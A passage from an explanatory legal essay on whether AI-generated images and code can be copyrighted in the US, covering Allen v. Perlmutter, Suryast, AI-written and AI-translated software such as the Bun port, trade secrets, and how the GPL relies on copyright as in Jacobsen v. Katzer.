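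The examiner agreed that Allen had added creative authorship after Midjourney produced the image, and offered to consider a registration limited to his own contributions. This would have required Allen to disclaim the Midjourney image, and he refused because he regarded the whole picture as his. The Office rejected the application, then rejected it twice more on reconsideration. Allen sued in the federal district court in Colorado in September 2024.

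Much of his case rests on a comparison with cameras. He argued that a camera captures the picture, yet no one disputes that the photographer is the author (quoted in Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection*). In August 2025 he asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he relied on *Feist* to argue that copyright requires very little creativity, and on *Burrow-Giles* to argue that creative choices matter more than the tool.

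Allen's motion also accused the Copyright Office of inventing its test. The test's question about the "traditional elements of authorship" comes from the Register's 1966 report, not the Copyright Act. Allen argued that courts have never refused photographers a copyright for lacking sufficient control over the result, so the Office could not demand such control from him. He added that even if the test applied, he met it, because the Office had acknowledged the many features that his prompts addressed. He also argued that the test was unconstitutional because it narrows the meaning of "author". *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) sets out these arguments in detail.

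The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief in support in September 2025. He pointed out that this was the first federal court to review the Office's test for people who create with prompts. He argued from the history of the Constitution's copyright clause and of the Act that the refusal conflicted with the statute and with Supreme Court precedent. He also said it ignored copyright's tradition of accommodating new technologies and the new ways of creating they bring.

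The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that most of the creative decisions in the picture were not Allen's. It agreed that using a machine does not rule out authorship, and said it had never found the picture insufficiently creative.

The brief's best evidence comes from Midjourney's instructions to users. Midjourney recommends short, simple sentences and warns that the system will randomise anything the user leaves out. It also warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. The record included twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", all showing green ceramic owls but with different shapes, shades and eyes. The Office could not make the same comparison with Allen's prompts because he had withheld them. That may also hurt him in court because, like Thaler, he cannot count on adding new facts there.

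The Office also responded to Allen's citation of *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which the Second Circuit remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental change and then adopt it. The Office replied that such a copyist adopts a change made by their own hand, whereas Allen wanted to adopt expression that Midjourney had generated. In a footnote, it said that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Even if the Office wins completely, the ruling might therefore offer little guidance on the tools that people use now.

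Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's case. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William Martinez as the judge in Allen's case. The case was still undecided in May, when IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) described it as fully briefed, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

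The ruling may not decide exactly how much control makes someone an author. Allen claimed the entire picture, so the judge could uphold the refusal by finding that more than a trivial part of it came from Midjourney. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court should send the application back for it to reconsider, not order a registration.

### Suryast and other pending disputes

Ankit Sahni's case involves a larger human contribution. Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI tool called RAGHAV render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused several times to register the result, *Suryast*, with a final refusal in December 2023. *Suryast U.S. Enterprises v. Perlmutter* was filed in the federal district court in Los Angeles on 8 May 2026, and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

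The complaint argues that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI instead of considering what Sahni had done. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni's case may be stronger than Allen's because Sahni started with his own photograph, which remains perceptible in the output. It also questions what Sahni could be expected to disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style.

Sahni's photograph is a good argument for partial protection, because the Copyright Office's report recognises human work that people can still perceive in an output. His choice of style helps much less, because painting in the manner of Van Gogh is an idea that anyone may use. If RAGHAV determined how that style was carried out, Sahni would have to disclaim the brushstrokes and colours. He could still own the copyright in the composition that came from his photograph.

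*Suryast* is also in dispute in Canada, where an automated system registered it without reviewing authorship. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, has asked a court to correct the register. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a US legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that someone made with seven prompts. If seven prompts were enough, nearly every user of an image generator would be an author.

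### Whether detailed prompting can be authorship

The best argument for treating people like Allen as authors has four premises. The first three are that an author may work through a machine, that copyright requires only a little creativity, and that authors don't need to foresee every detail of the result. The fourth is that a person who writes detailed prompts and refines them until the output matches what they imagined has determined enough of its expression to be its author.

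The Office accepts the first premise, as it must after *Burrow-Giles*. It also accepts the second, but requires the creativity to be in the expression the person claims. A client who writes a creative brief for a portrait may own the copyright in the brief, but the painter owns the copyright in the portrait. Similarly, an original prompt may have its own copyright without giving its writer any rights in the picture.

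On the third premise, Allen is right that photographers benefit from luck. Someone can own the copyright in a holiday snap after a second's thought, while Allen spent far longer on his picture. But by pointing the camera, the photographer fixes the viewpoint and framing exactly, and chance operates within those limits. With Midjourney in 2022, chance and the model's training also determined much of the framing, lighting and detail. Under *Harney*, even the photographer doesn't own everything the camera happened to record. The comparison supports protection for what Allen determined, which is less than he asked for.

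The case depends on the remaining premise, the fourth. The owl pitchers are good evidence against it, because features that change whenever someone repeats the same prompt cannot have come from the prompt. The Office does not emphasise that, by the same reasoning, features that stay the same every time may well have come from the prompt, and could be expression if they are specific enough. "An owl-shaped pitcher" is plainly an idea, but a page of instructions that fixes the position, clothing and gesture of each figure is much harder to dismiss as one. Allen may have written instructions like these, but this cannot be checked because he withheld his prompts.

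His supporters could add that he steered the system through his choices. The Office answers that nothing in the record shows that his first 623 prompts influenced the 624th, and that he could only accept or reject whole images. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the variations feature, which used the image he had chosen as the basis for the next four, so his choice did influence what came next. But a gardener also influences how plants grow by choosing which to keep, and the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in the garden in *Kelley*. To count as authorship, the choices would probably have to determine particular features of the picture, as Keirsey's did when he decided what to regenerate and where.

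The comparison to a commissioned artist is also imperfect. In *CCNV v. Reid*, the sculptor could own the copyright if the client did not. Allen is the only human candidate for author of the Midjourney image, so if he isn't the author, nobody is. Copyright law does not require every work to have an author, and nobody owned a copyright in Rural's telephone listings either.

On the evidence in *Allen*, the Office has the better argument. But that evidence concerns an image generator from 2022, and the argument becomes weaker as systems follow detailed instructions more faithfully. If a person's prompt already contains most of the expression and leaves the system nothing important to decide, that person is in Andrien's position, with the AI system in place of the printer.

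## Which parts of AI-written code have an author

To claim copyright in AI-written code, a programmer has to show that the expression in it is theirs, as Andrien did with his map. This is harder with software than with pictures because copyright protects less of a program. Evren, who writes about the law of AI products in the newsletter *Legal Layer*, noted in 2026 that no court had yet applied the human-authorship requirement to the output of an AI coding tool. None appears to have done so by early December.

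In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against programmers who had sued over GitHub's Copilot. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, explains that the case involved section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright notices and similar information. Fenwick, a law firm, summarises the ruling in *Nothing to Remove* as a holding that Copilot creates new code rather than copies stripped of that information. That holding doesn't settle whether the new code has an author.

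### What copyright leaves out of any program

Even a program written entirely by a person contains a lot that copyright doesn't protect. The Supreme Court explained why in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Selden had published a book that described a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it, and Baker sold very similar forms. The Court held that the copyright in the book covered neither the system nor the forms, because anyone who used the system would need forms like them.

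The doctrine of merger grew out of this case. If there are only one or two practical ways to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and anyone may copy it. CONTU applied this to software in its 1978 report, which said that when particular instructions are the only and essential means of doing a task, other programmers may use them. For example, if the traffic program has to send video calls ahead of file downloads, there is hardly any other way to write a line that compares two priority numbers and picks the larger.

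The leading case on applying these rules to a whole program is *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a Second Circuit opinion that Digital Law Online reproduces. An Altai programmer copied code from ADAPTER, a Computer Associates program, into Altai's product. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite those parts. Computer Associates argued that the new version still infringed because it kept ADAPTER's structure.

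The court set out a three-step test: abstraction, filtration and comparison. The judge first works backwards from the code to the program's purpose, describing the program at each level in between: individual instructions, the modules that group them, and what those modules do together. At each level, the judge then filters out ideas, elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints, and material in the public domain. Finally, the judge compares what is left with the defendant's program to decide whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is.

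The outside constraints include the hardware, compatibility with other programs, and common programming practice. Philip Greenspun's website has two examples of what a judge should arguably filter out: a standard fast sorting method such as Quicksort, because there are few sensible ways to sort, and a call to a standard library that is the only way to display text on an Android phone.

Making code more efficient can therefore reduce its copyright protection. The Second Circuit reasoned that the more efficient a set of modules is, the closer it comes to the idea behind it, and that programmers who aim for efficiency will often arrive at the same design independently. It ruled that Altai's rewritten version did not infringe.

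The human-authorship requirement changes nothing for some AI-written code, because that code couldn't be copyrighted even if a person had written it. But a judge who filters out public-domain material would presumably filter out AI-generated material too. A programmer who sues over a program that mixes human-written and AI-generated code would have to show that the defendant copied something that a person wrote or arranged, and that wasn't dictated by its function.

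### Completions and one-sentence requests

Suppose a programmer writing the traffic program by hand types the start of a loop over the waiting data and accepts the editor's suggestion for the rest of the line. The programmer didn't write the suggested words, but the surrounding code already determines the variable names and what has to happen next, so the line would probably merge with its idea even if the programmer had typed it.

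The copyright claim to the program as a whole is strong. The Copyright Office says in its report that AI-generated elements do not affect the copyright in a larger human-authored work, and gives the example of a film with AI-generated special effects. The claim gets weaker if completions supply whole functions, because a programmer who accepts a forty-line function unchanged has made none of the choices it may contain.

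A request to a coding agent usually leaves much more open. Evren describes a developer who types "build a rate limiting module for the API". Such a module caps how many requests each client can send. The agent plans the work, writes five files and goes through three versions. The developer reviews the result, runs the tests and adds the module to the product.

The developer's claim to authorship of this module is about as weak as a human claim gets. The developer said what the module should do, and the agent chose the algorithm, file structure, names and error handling. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the software customer had said far more about what she wanted, and the Ninth Circuit still compared someone who supplies an idea for a program to someone who supplies the disk it is stored on. Reviewing and testing the module shows that it works, but copyright does not protect function.

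Evren calls the developer's position unresolved but thinks that code accepted verbatim probably has no copyright protection. The law firm Vorys says that a company using vague prompts may have rights only in later human edits and in the choice and arrangement of modules. The prompt itself is probably too short to be copyrighted.

### Specifications, pseudocode and compilers

Now suppose the developer first writes a six-page specification. It describes the module's parts, outlines each part's steps in pseudocode (ordinary words laid out like a program), and includes forty tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. The agent then writes code to match the specification.

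The developer owns the copyright in the specification. Michael Justus, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, suggests in Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) that copyrights in such documents may become a company's most valuable ones when agents write the code. But the copyright in a specification doesn't automatically cover the program it describes, just as Selden's copyright in his book gave him no rights over the bookkeeping forms. The developer can claim copyright in the code only where the code keeps expression from the specification.

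The tests hardly help with that, because they specify only what the module must do, and thousands of differently written modules could pass all forty. A list of requirements has the same weakness. In *Ashton-Tate v. Ross* (1990), a programmer gave a colleague a handwritten list of commands that their spreadsheet should offer. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not make him a joint author of the part his colleague wrote, because a co-author must contribute something that copyright could protect by itself.

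A developer can contribute more by writing pseudocode, which may specify how the module divides into functions, what each function passes to the next and the order of the steps. If the agent keeps all of that, the structure came from the developer. The pseudocode is like a drawing that an artist has an AI system enhance, since the human contribution is still perceptible in the output. The developer has a fairly good claim to the structure, apart from whatever a court would filter out under *Altai*, but a poor claim to the wording of individual lines.

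The Kernochan Center, a copyright institute at Columbia Law School, warned the Copyright Office that giving prompt writers rights over every possible output would come close to granting copyright in a method, which section 102(b) forbids. This is a good argument against claiming code through tests or requirements, since the developer would then own every program that passed the tests or met the requirements. It is weaker against a claim based on pseudocode, which covers only programs that keep the pseudocode's structure.

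Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office did not accept this for the systems available in January 2025. But an agent given pseudocode so detailed that it only has to supply the syntax may already be in the same position as Andrien's printer.

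Some programmers make a broader argument from compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions. A compiler generates every byte of the compiled file, but the source code's owner still holds the copyright in that file. They argue that if English is now a programming language, whoever writes the prompt should own the resulting code.

The Copyright Office's test is human control, not predictability. So the decisive legal difference between a compiler and an AI system is not, as is often argued, that a compiler gives the same output for the same input and an AI system usually doesn't. The Office notes in its report that some AI systems let users fix a starting number, called a seed, to get nearly identical results each time. Even if a one-sentence request produced exactly the same module every time, the module would still contain hundreds of choices that the developer never made.

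A compiler's output has an author because the source code already contained the expression. The programmer chose the functions, the data and the order of the steps, and the compiler carries those choices over by fixed rules. The compiler also settles some details itself, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, but these serve efficiency, so they would hardly count as expression even if a person had chosen them. Programs that two compilers produce from the same source will differ in such details, but two AI agents given the same sentence may produce programs that share little except their purpose.

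Writing source code doesn't give a programmer rights over everything in the compiled program. For example, a programmer can write one line that calls a library's sorting routine, and the compiled program may then contain the whole routine. The programmer isn't the author of that routine, which belongs to whoever wrote the library. An AI agent that fills in what a short prompt left out does much the same job as the library, except that no person wrote what the agent adds. A specification works like source code only where it determines how the program does its job, not just what the job is.

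### Translation and the port of Bun

The compiler comparison works best for translation, because a person has already written a complete program before the AI system starts. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and wrote the first version himself in a year, without AI, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors kept crashing Bun. The Rust language prevents many of these errors. In May 2026, a few months after Anthropic bought Bun, Sumner had Claude translate the program's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

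Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to remain in memory, which Rust code often has to state explicitly. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 Zig files, and two other agents reviewed each piece of work. He monitored the output, but when something went wrong he generally had Claude change the process instead of correcting the code by hand. He wanted Rust that looked like a mechanical conversion, and within days he saw how closely it matched the original.

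A human translator would own the copyright in what they added, but nobody owns what Claude added. Translation does not cancel the copyright in the original, so anyone who copies the Rust version also copies whatever human expression survives from the Zig version. Claude translated the code file by file, which suggests that much of the structure survives. FSFE argues more generally that human-written source code limits the forms an AI system's modified version can take, which helps the output keep traces of its human author's work.

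Humans therefore have a strong claim to the structure the translated program inherited and a weak claim to anything new in it. Much of the wording of the Rust code and many of the decisions about memory came from Claude, although a court might treat those decisions as functional and so not protected by copyright, whoever made them. Sumner also planned to rework the code gradually into more natural Rust. If agents do that too, less of the human original may remain after each round.

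Some of what remains may not be Sumner's. He started Bun by porting part of another project, esbuild, line by line and by hand. Any of esbuild's expression that survived both translations still belongs to esbuild's copyright owners.

The Copyright Office has dealt with similar disputes over pictures. It registered *Rose Enigma*, which Kris Kashtanova made by having an AI system turn a drawing into a realistic image, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained clearly perceptible. It refused to register *Suryast*, and said in its report that, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, Sahni's photograph was not clearly visible in the result. Bun would probably be easier for a court to assess than *Suryast*, because the court could compare each Zig file with its Rust counterpart.

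### Reworking an agent's draft by hand

In the example of the one-sentence rate limiter, the developer might rework the agent's five files by merging two of them, splitting a long function into three, changing how the module stores its counts and rewriting the error handling from scratch. The developer's claim to the new error handling is as strong as for any handwritten code. The new structure may also qualify as a creative arrangement of material that nobody owns. Anyone may still copy the parts that the developer didn't change.

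Edward Lee, the law professor who supported Allen, warns in *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026) that copyright in an arrangement is thin and protects only against nearly identical copies. A competitor could take the agent's functions and organise them differently. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, and Justus adds that a standard arrangement of standard components may not qualify either. A small rate limiter could easily fail to qualify on these grounds, while a large program leaves much more room for original structure.

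A developer can also restructure code by giving the agent further instructions. Asking it to "make this cleaner" adds only an idea. Selecting a particular function and dictating its replacement is closer to what Keirsey did with his picture. The Office cites ChatGPT's canvas feature, which lets users edit code directly and point the system to specific parts, as a tool that can give people this kind of control.

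Public projects face a further problem because they usually keep every earlier version of their code. If the developer saved the agent's draft before editing it, anyone can find and copy that draft in the project's history.

### Employers and AI companies' terms

Most professional programmers write code for an employer. The work-made-for-hire rule makes the employer the author only of what the employee would otherwise have authored. If the employee typed a one-sentence prompt and approved the result, the employer gains no copyright in the code. Evren says that the employer owns an employee's code whether the employee typed it or Claude Code generated it, but this is right only about which of the two has the better claim. The company can't treat the agent as its employee either, because the court rejected that argument when Thaler made it.

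An employment contract also can't give an employer copyright in code that Claude alone wrote. Evren describes a San Francisco developer who used Claude both at work and for a fitness app he built in his free time. His employer claimed the app because Claude had been able to see the company's files. Evren thinks the argument fails, since having access to a file doesn't make Claude's output a derivative work of it. Even if the contract did cover the app, the employer might be able to enforce it against the developer, but not against a stranger who copied the parts that Claude alone wrote.

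AI companies cannot supply the missing copyright either. According to Evren, Anthropic assigns its output to users under both its consumer and its commercial terms. But an assignment transfers only the rights that the company has, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the user wrote the module. The assignment stops Anthropic from claiming the code later, but it gives the user no rights against anyone else. Anthropic's commercial terms also promise to defend customers against infringement claims over authorised use, but that promise does not help a customer stop others from copying the code.

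Anthropic has faced the same problem with its own code. On 31 March 2026 it accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, and it then sent 8,000 takedown notices, according to Evren, to have copies removed. These notices depend on copyright, but the product's lead engineer had said publicly that the AI wrote all of his recent contributions. No court has decided whether Anthropic's claim was valid. Even a thin copyright in the code's arrangement could cover copies of the whole program, but it would be much less useful against someone who took individual files.

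### Whether existing law already protects this code

Guadamuz argues that lawyers can no longer ignore the issue. He says that either large amounts of software have no copyright or the law has to adapt, unless the legal tools to protect it already exist, a possibility he takes seriously. He traces the common belief that AI works have no copyright largely to the disputes over *Zarya of the Dawn*, Allen's picture and *Thaler*, which are all American. British law, by contrast, treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Guadamuz also suspects that many popular AI videos would qualify for copyright because someone created their characters by traditional methods before animating them with AI.

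None of those American disputes was about software, and much professional programming involves more human work than a single prompt. People who write detailed pseudocode, translate their own programs or rework an agent's drafts can probably claim some copyright under existing US law. Lee goes further, arguing that established precedents already make people authors when they produce an original selection and arrangement through "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes all the code. The arrangement might be in the program's modules, architecture or screen displays.

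Marsha Gentner, a lawyer quoted in *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026), defends copyright in AI-written code with the same comparison to photography that Allen used. Another lawyer, Susan Goldsmith, told Jahner that it is unsettled whether directing an AI system can amount to authorship, but that the answer so far seems to be no.

FSFE takes the stricter view that prompts convey only ideas. It advises developers who want copyright to structure their programs themselves and use AI systems only to help implement them. FSFE and Lee agree that a person can own an original program structure, but they differ over whether a person can create one through prompts. The answer should depend on who chose the structure. A developer who dictates an unusual architecture has a much better claim than one who accepts whatever the agent proposes.

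Guadamuz also stresses how much depends on software copyright, including licences, company valuations, mergers and investment. This may be a reason for Congress to act, and Lee suggests a limited new right for vibe-coded programs if thin copyright proves inadequate. But that dependence does not show that anyone is the author of the code. Computer Associates made a similar argument in *Altai*, warning that programmers would not invest in good program structures without broad protection. The Second Circuit rejected it, relying on *Feist*, because effort alone does not make a work copyrightable. Existing law probably protects much of the code that people design or rework in detail, but the reasons for protecting that code don't apply to modules that agents write from short requests.

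### Records and trade secrets

Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

Evren recommends keeping logs of prompts, design notes that predate the code, and descriptions of each change that record what the person did. A note that the developer restructured the agent's modules, rejected its way of managing data and rewrote the error handling is evidence of authorship, while "Add rate limiting module" is not. Justus would also record the suggestions people rejected, though he warns that nobody has tested whether courts will accept software that tracks which lines a person wrote.

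A company still needs such records after it registers a program and disclaims the AI-generated code. In a lawsuit, it would have to prove that the defendant copied the human-authored part, and Justus says in Bloomberg Law that it is unclear how best to prove this.

A complete log can also help the defendant if it shows only one-sentence prompts, and so can an advertisement that says AI wrote the code. In *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), Lee criticises engineers and companies for boasting that AI wrote every line of their programs. Under the Copyright Office's approach, such a boast comes close to admitting that nobody owns the code. It would not bind a company as firmly as Thaler's statements to the Office bound him, but a defendant's lawyer would certainly quote it. Lee told Jahner that these boasts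 have become less common.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't require an author, so it can cover code that an agent wrote. But lawyers told Jahner that putting code through a public chatbot probably destroys the secret, and they advised companies to run AI systems entirely on their own servers. Paul Keller, one of those lawyers, added that a defendant's expert might get nearly identical code by prompting a chatbot, and then argue that the code was never secret.

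A leak can also end trade secret protection. Avery Williams, another lawyer, pointed out that a company whose secret code leaked could once rely on copyright instead, but cannot if AI wrote the software. Patents may cover a new method, but only if it meets strict requirements and the company discloses it to the public. Trade secrecy does not protect a free-software project that publishes all its source code.

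## How the GPL uses copyright to bind people who copy code

A project that publishes its source code can't control it through secrecy, so the GPL relies on copyright. The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991) describes how developers copyright their software and then offer everyone a licence to copy, distribute and modify it. Without copyright, a contract could still bind some people who copy the software, but far fewer.

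### What the licence permits and when permission ends

Version 2 of the GPL applies only to copying, distributing and modifying a program, which copyright already reserves to the owner. It does not restrict running the program.

Under section 1, anyone who distributes the source code unchanged must keep the copyright and warranty notices and include the text of the licence. Section 2 also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to mark and date the changes and license the whole work to everyone under the GPL, free of charge. Section 3 covers compiled copies, like the one in each router. The router company can supply the source code with the router or enclose a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone for no more than the cost of copying.

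Section 2 makes no claim to "work written entirely by you". The router company owns the video-call feature it wrote and, if the feature is an independent work, may sell it separately on any terms. The GPL applies to the feature only when the company distributes it as part of the modified traffic program, because the owners of the original program control who may distribute derivative works.

Under section 4, a company that breaks the conditions automatically loses its permission to copy, modify and distribute the program. Its customers keep theirs as long as they comply, because under section 6 every recipient gets a licence directly from the original licensor, not from whoever supplied the copy. A customer who bought a router from a company in breach may therefore still share the program, and anyone who gets a copy from that customer has the same permission on the same conditions.

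The router company might argue that it never agreed to these terms. Under section 5, recipients don't have to accept the licence, since they haven't signed it, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". Unless the company accepted the GPL, and with it the duty to meet the conditions, it had no permission to put the program in its routers and infringed the copyright with the first one it sold. To avoid the conditions lawfully, it would have to get separate permission from the copyright owners or leave the program out.

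This argument works against people who never signed anything because copyright binds everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner. A person can also infringe without intending to, as FSFE explains in connection with AI output, so a company that found the program on an old disk with the licence text missing would still need permission to copy it.

Version 3 works the same way but refers to copyright more explicitly. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) defines "propagate" as doing anything that would infringe copyright without permission, apart from running the program or modifying a private copy. To "convey" a work is to propagate it in a way that lets others make or receive copies. Sections 5 and 6 keep version 2's main conditions on modified versions and compiled copies. For consumer products, section 6 generally also requires any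 information a customer needs to install a modified version, such as a cryptographic key. Version 2 does not expressly require this, a difference that came up in the dispute over Vizio's televisions, described below.

Section 8 of version 3 is more forgiving than section 4 of version 2. A violator who stops gets permission back provisionally, then permanently if the copyright holder does not complain within 60 days. A first-time violator who receives a complaint can still keep the permission by fixing the problem within 30 days. Sections 9 and 10 repeat version 2's rules that distributing the program signals acceptance of the licence and that each recipient gets a licence from the original licensors.

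### Conditions and promises in Jacobsen v. Katzer

The argument from section 5 holds only if breaking a licence condition is copyright infringement. A company could reply that the owner has already allowed everyone to copy the program, so a distributor who withholds the source code has merely broken a promise. If so, the owner could sue only for breach of contract.

The leading decision on this point is Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen managed the Java Model Railroad Interface (JMRI), a volunteer project that published DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips that control model trains. JMRI released DecoderPro under the Artistic License, another free-software licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, Decoder Commander, that included files from DecoderPro. The company left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence, the source of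 the files and a description of the changes.

Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying until the case was decided. The trial court refused because it read the Artistic License as so broad that violating its terms could be a breach of contract but not copyright infringement.

The Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). It distinguished conditions, which limit what the licence permits, from covenants, which are separate promises. Someone who copies without meeting a condition acts outside the licence and infringes the copyright. If they only break a covenant, they are still licensed, so the owner can sue only under contract law.

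The court found conditions in the Artistic License because the licence described its terms as conditions and granted permission to copy and modify "provided that" the user met them, wording that usually signals a condition under California law. The court also rejected Katzer's argument that, because the program was free, Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect. Attribution and records of changes led users back to the project, where some might improve it.

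The Federal Circuit stressed the effect on remedies. Contract law mostly compensates for lost money, and both sides conceded at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate the loss. The judges wrote that without injunctions, restrictions like these "might well be rendered meaningless". At the time, courts in the Ninth Circuit presumed that a copyright owner who was likely to win would suffer irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to get.

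The Supreme Court tightened the standard for preliminary injunctions later in 2008, so Jacobsen could no longer rely on that presumption. The trial court then refused him a preliminary injunction again because he had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

No appeals court had interpreted an open-source licence before Jacobsen's case, according to a filing by his lawyers on the JMRI website. The GPL also uses the phrase that persuaded the court, "provided that". Version 2 permits modification and distribution "provided that you also meet all of these conditions", and section 5 of version 3 has nearly identical wording.

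*Jacobsen* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent cases, and it took this one only because Jacobsen had also challenged one of Katzer's patents. It applied Ninth Circuit law, but its ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit added that breaking a license condition is infringement only if the condition is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A ban on cheating in an online game failed that test. The GPL's main conditions should pass, because they apply when someone copies or distributes the program.

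Winning an infringement case does not necessarily get anyone the source code, because courts usually order the infringer to stop distributing the software and pay damages. Companies often publish their code because that is cheaper than recalling a product. In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences, sued 14 electronics companies. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reported that 13 of them had settled or were negotiating. The other was Westinghouse, whose televisions contained BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of basic system tools. Westinghouse lost by default, so the Conservancy's arguments were not tested in court, but the judgment awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered Westinghouse to stop distributing the software.

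### Who can sue, and when

Under *Feist*, a plaintiff in an infringement case has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Katzer admitted copying and did not dispute Jacobsen's copyright, so the appeal was only about the licence. In a case about AI-written code, the defendant would start by disputing the copyright.

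Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act allows only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right to sue for infringement of that right. The GPL gives everyone who receives a program the same non-exclusive permission to copy it, which does not give them standing to sue. A customer who wants the source code for GPL software in a router therefore cannot sue for infringement, although the GPL exists largely to benefit such users.

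Many free-software projects have no single owner, because each contributor or their employer usually owns the code that the contributor wrote. A Linux developer can therefore sue over kernel code they own but not over a colleague's. An organisation that wants to enforce the licence needs a transfer of copyright or an owner willing to be a plaintiff. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that an owner cannot transfer just the right to sue. If a coding agent wrote the traffic program from a two-line request, the programmer probably has nothing to transfer. Adding a copyright line with the programmer's name to the top of each file, as the GPL's instructions recommend, doesn't make the programmer the author.

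Section 411(a) also requires the owner of a US work to get either a registration or a refusal from the Copyright Office before suing, as Sauer and colleagues explained to the Supreme Court in *Thaler*. Applying isn't enough, because the Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that the owner must wait for the Office to act.

If the Office refuses to register the traffic program because an agent wrote it, the programmer can still sue the router company and argue that the prompts were authorship. The programmer must notify the Register, who may join the case on that issue. Such a suit could produce the first ruling on who is the author of an agent's code.

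An owner who registers a copyright too late, usually after the infringement began, cannot recover attorney's fees or statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of loss. Statutory damages matter more for free software than for most works, because the owner of a program that anyone can download for free will struggle to prove lost sales. A registered copyright is also automatically presumed valid only if the owner registered it within five years of publication. A defendant could try to rebut that presumption with the project's own change history if the commits name Claude as co-author.

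### Undisclosed AI code in a registration

A programmer who registers a program without disclaiming the AI-generated parts gives the defendant another argument. Under section 411(b), a registration with inaccurate information still allows the owner to sue unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth. When a defendant alleges this, the court must ask the Register whether the Office would have refused.

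In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the facts or the law in an application does not invalidate a copyright registration. Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in one application. The Copyright Office allows this only if the owner published the works together, but Unicolors had at first offered some of the designs only to particular customers. After a jury found that H&M had copied one of the designs, H&M argued that the registration was invalid. The Ninth Circuit held that Unicolors had known the relevant facts and that misunderstanding the law was no excuse. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

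This rule favors free-software projects. FSFE observes that it is now nearly impossible to tell whether a particular line of code came from an AI system, so projects depend on their contributors to be honest about it. A maintainer who registers a program without knowing that a volunteer used an agent has made a mistake of fact. A programmer who knows that an agent wrote the code, but sincerely believes that directing the agent was authorship, has at most made a mistake of law on a question courts have not settled.

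But courts do not have to believe every applicant who claims ignorance. The Supreme Court said that they may infer knowledge from circumstances, such as the rule's complexity and the applicant's experience, and that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. The Copyright Office has told applicants since March 2023 to disclaim AI-generated material. A software company with copyright lawyers, whose engineers say Claude wrote everything, would have trouble claiming it did not know about this instruction.

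The second requirement is easier for a defendant to meet when AI wrote much of the program. The Office refused Allen's claim to his whole picture, so it would presumably tell a court that it would also have refused an unlimited claim to a program made largely by an agent.

An owner who loses a registration this way can apply again with a proper disclaimer and then sue, but may be unable to recover statutory damages and attorney's fees for copying that began before the new registration. The Office accepts corrections to existing registrations, so a project that discovers undisclosed AI code before a dispute can correct its registration cheaply.

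### Enforcing the GPL as a contract

Only a copyright owner can enforce a copyright, so some people hope that contract law could be used instead. Two California cases support the view that the GPL can be a contract, but the software in both cases had a copyright owner.

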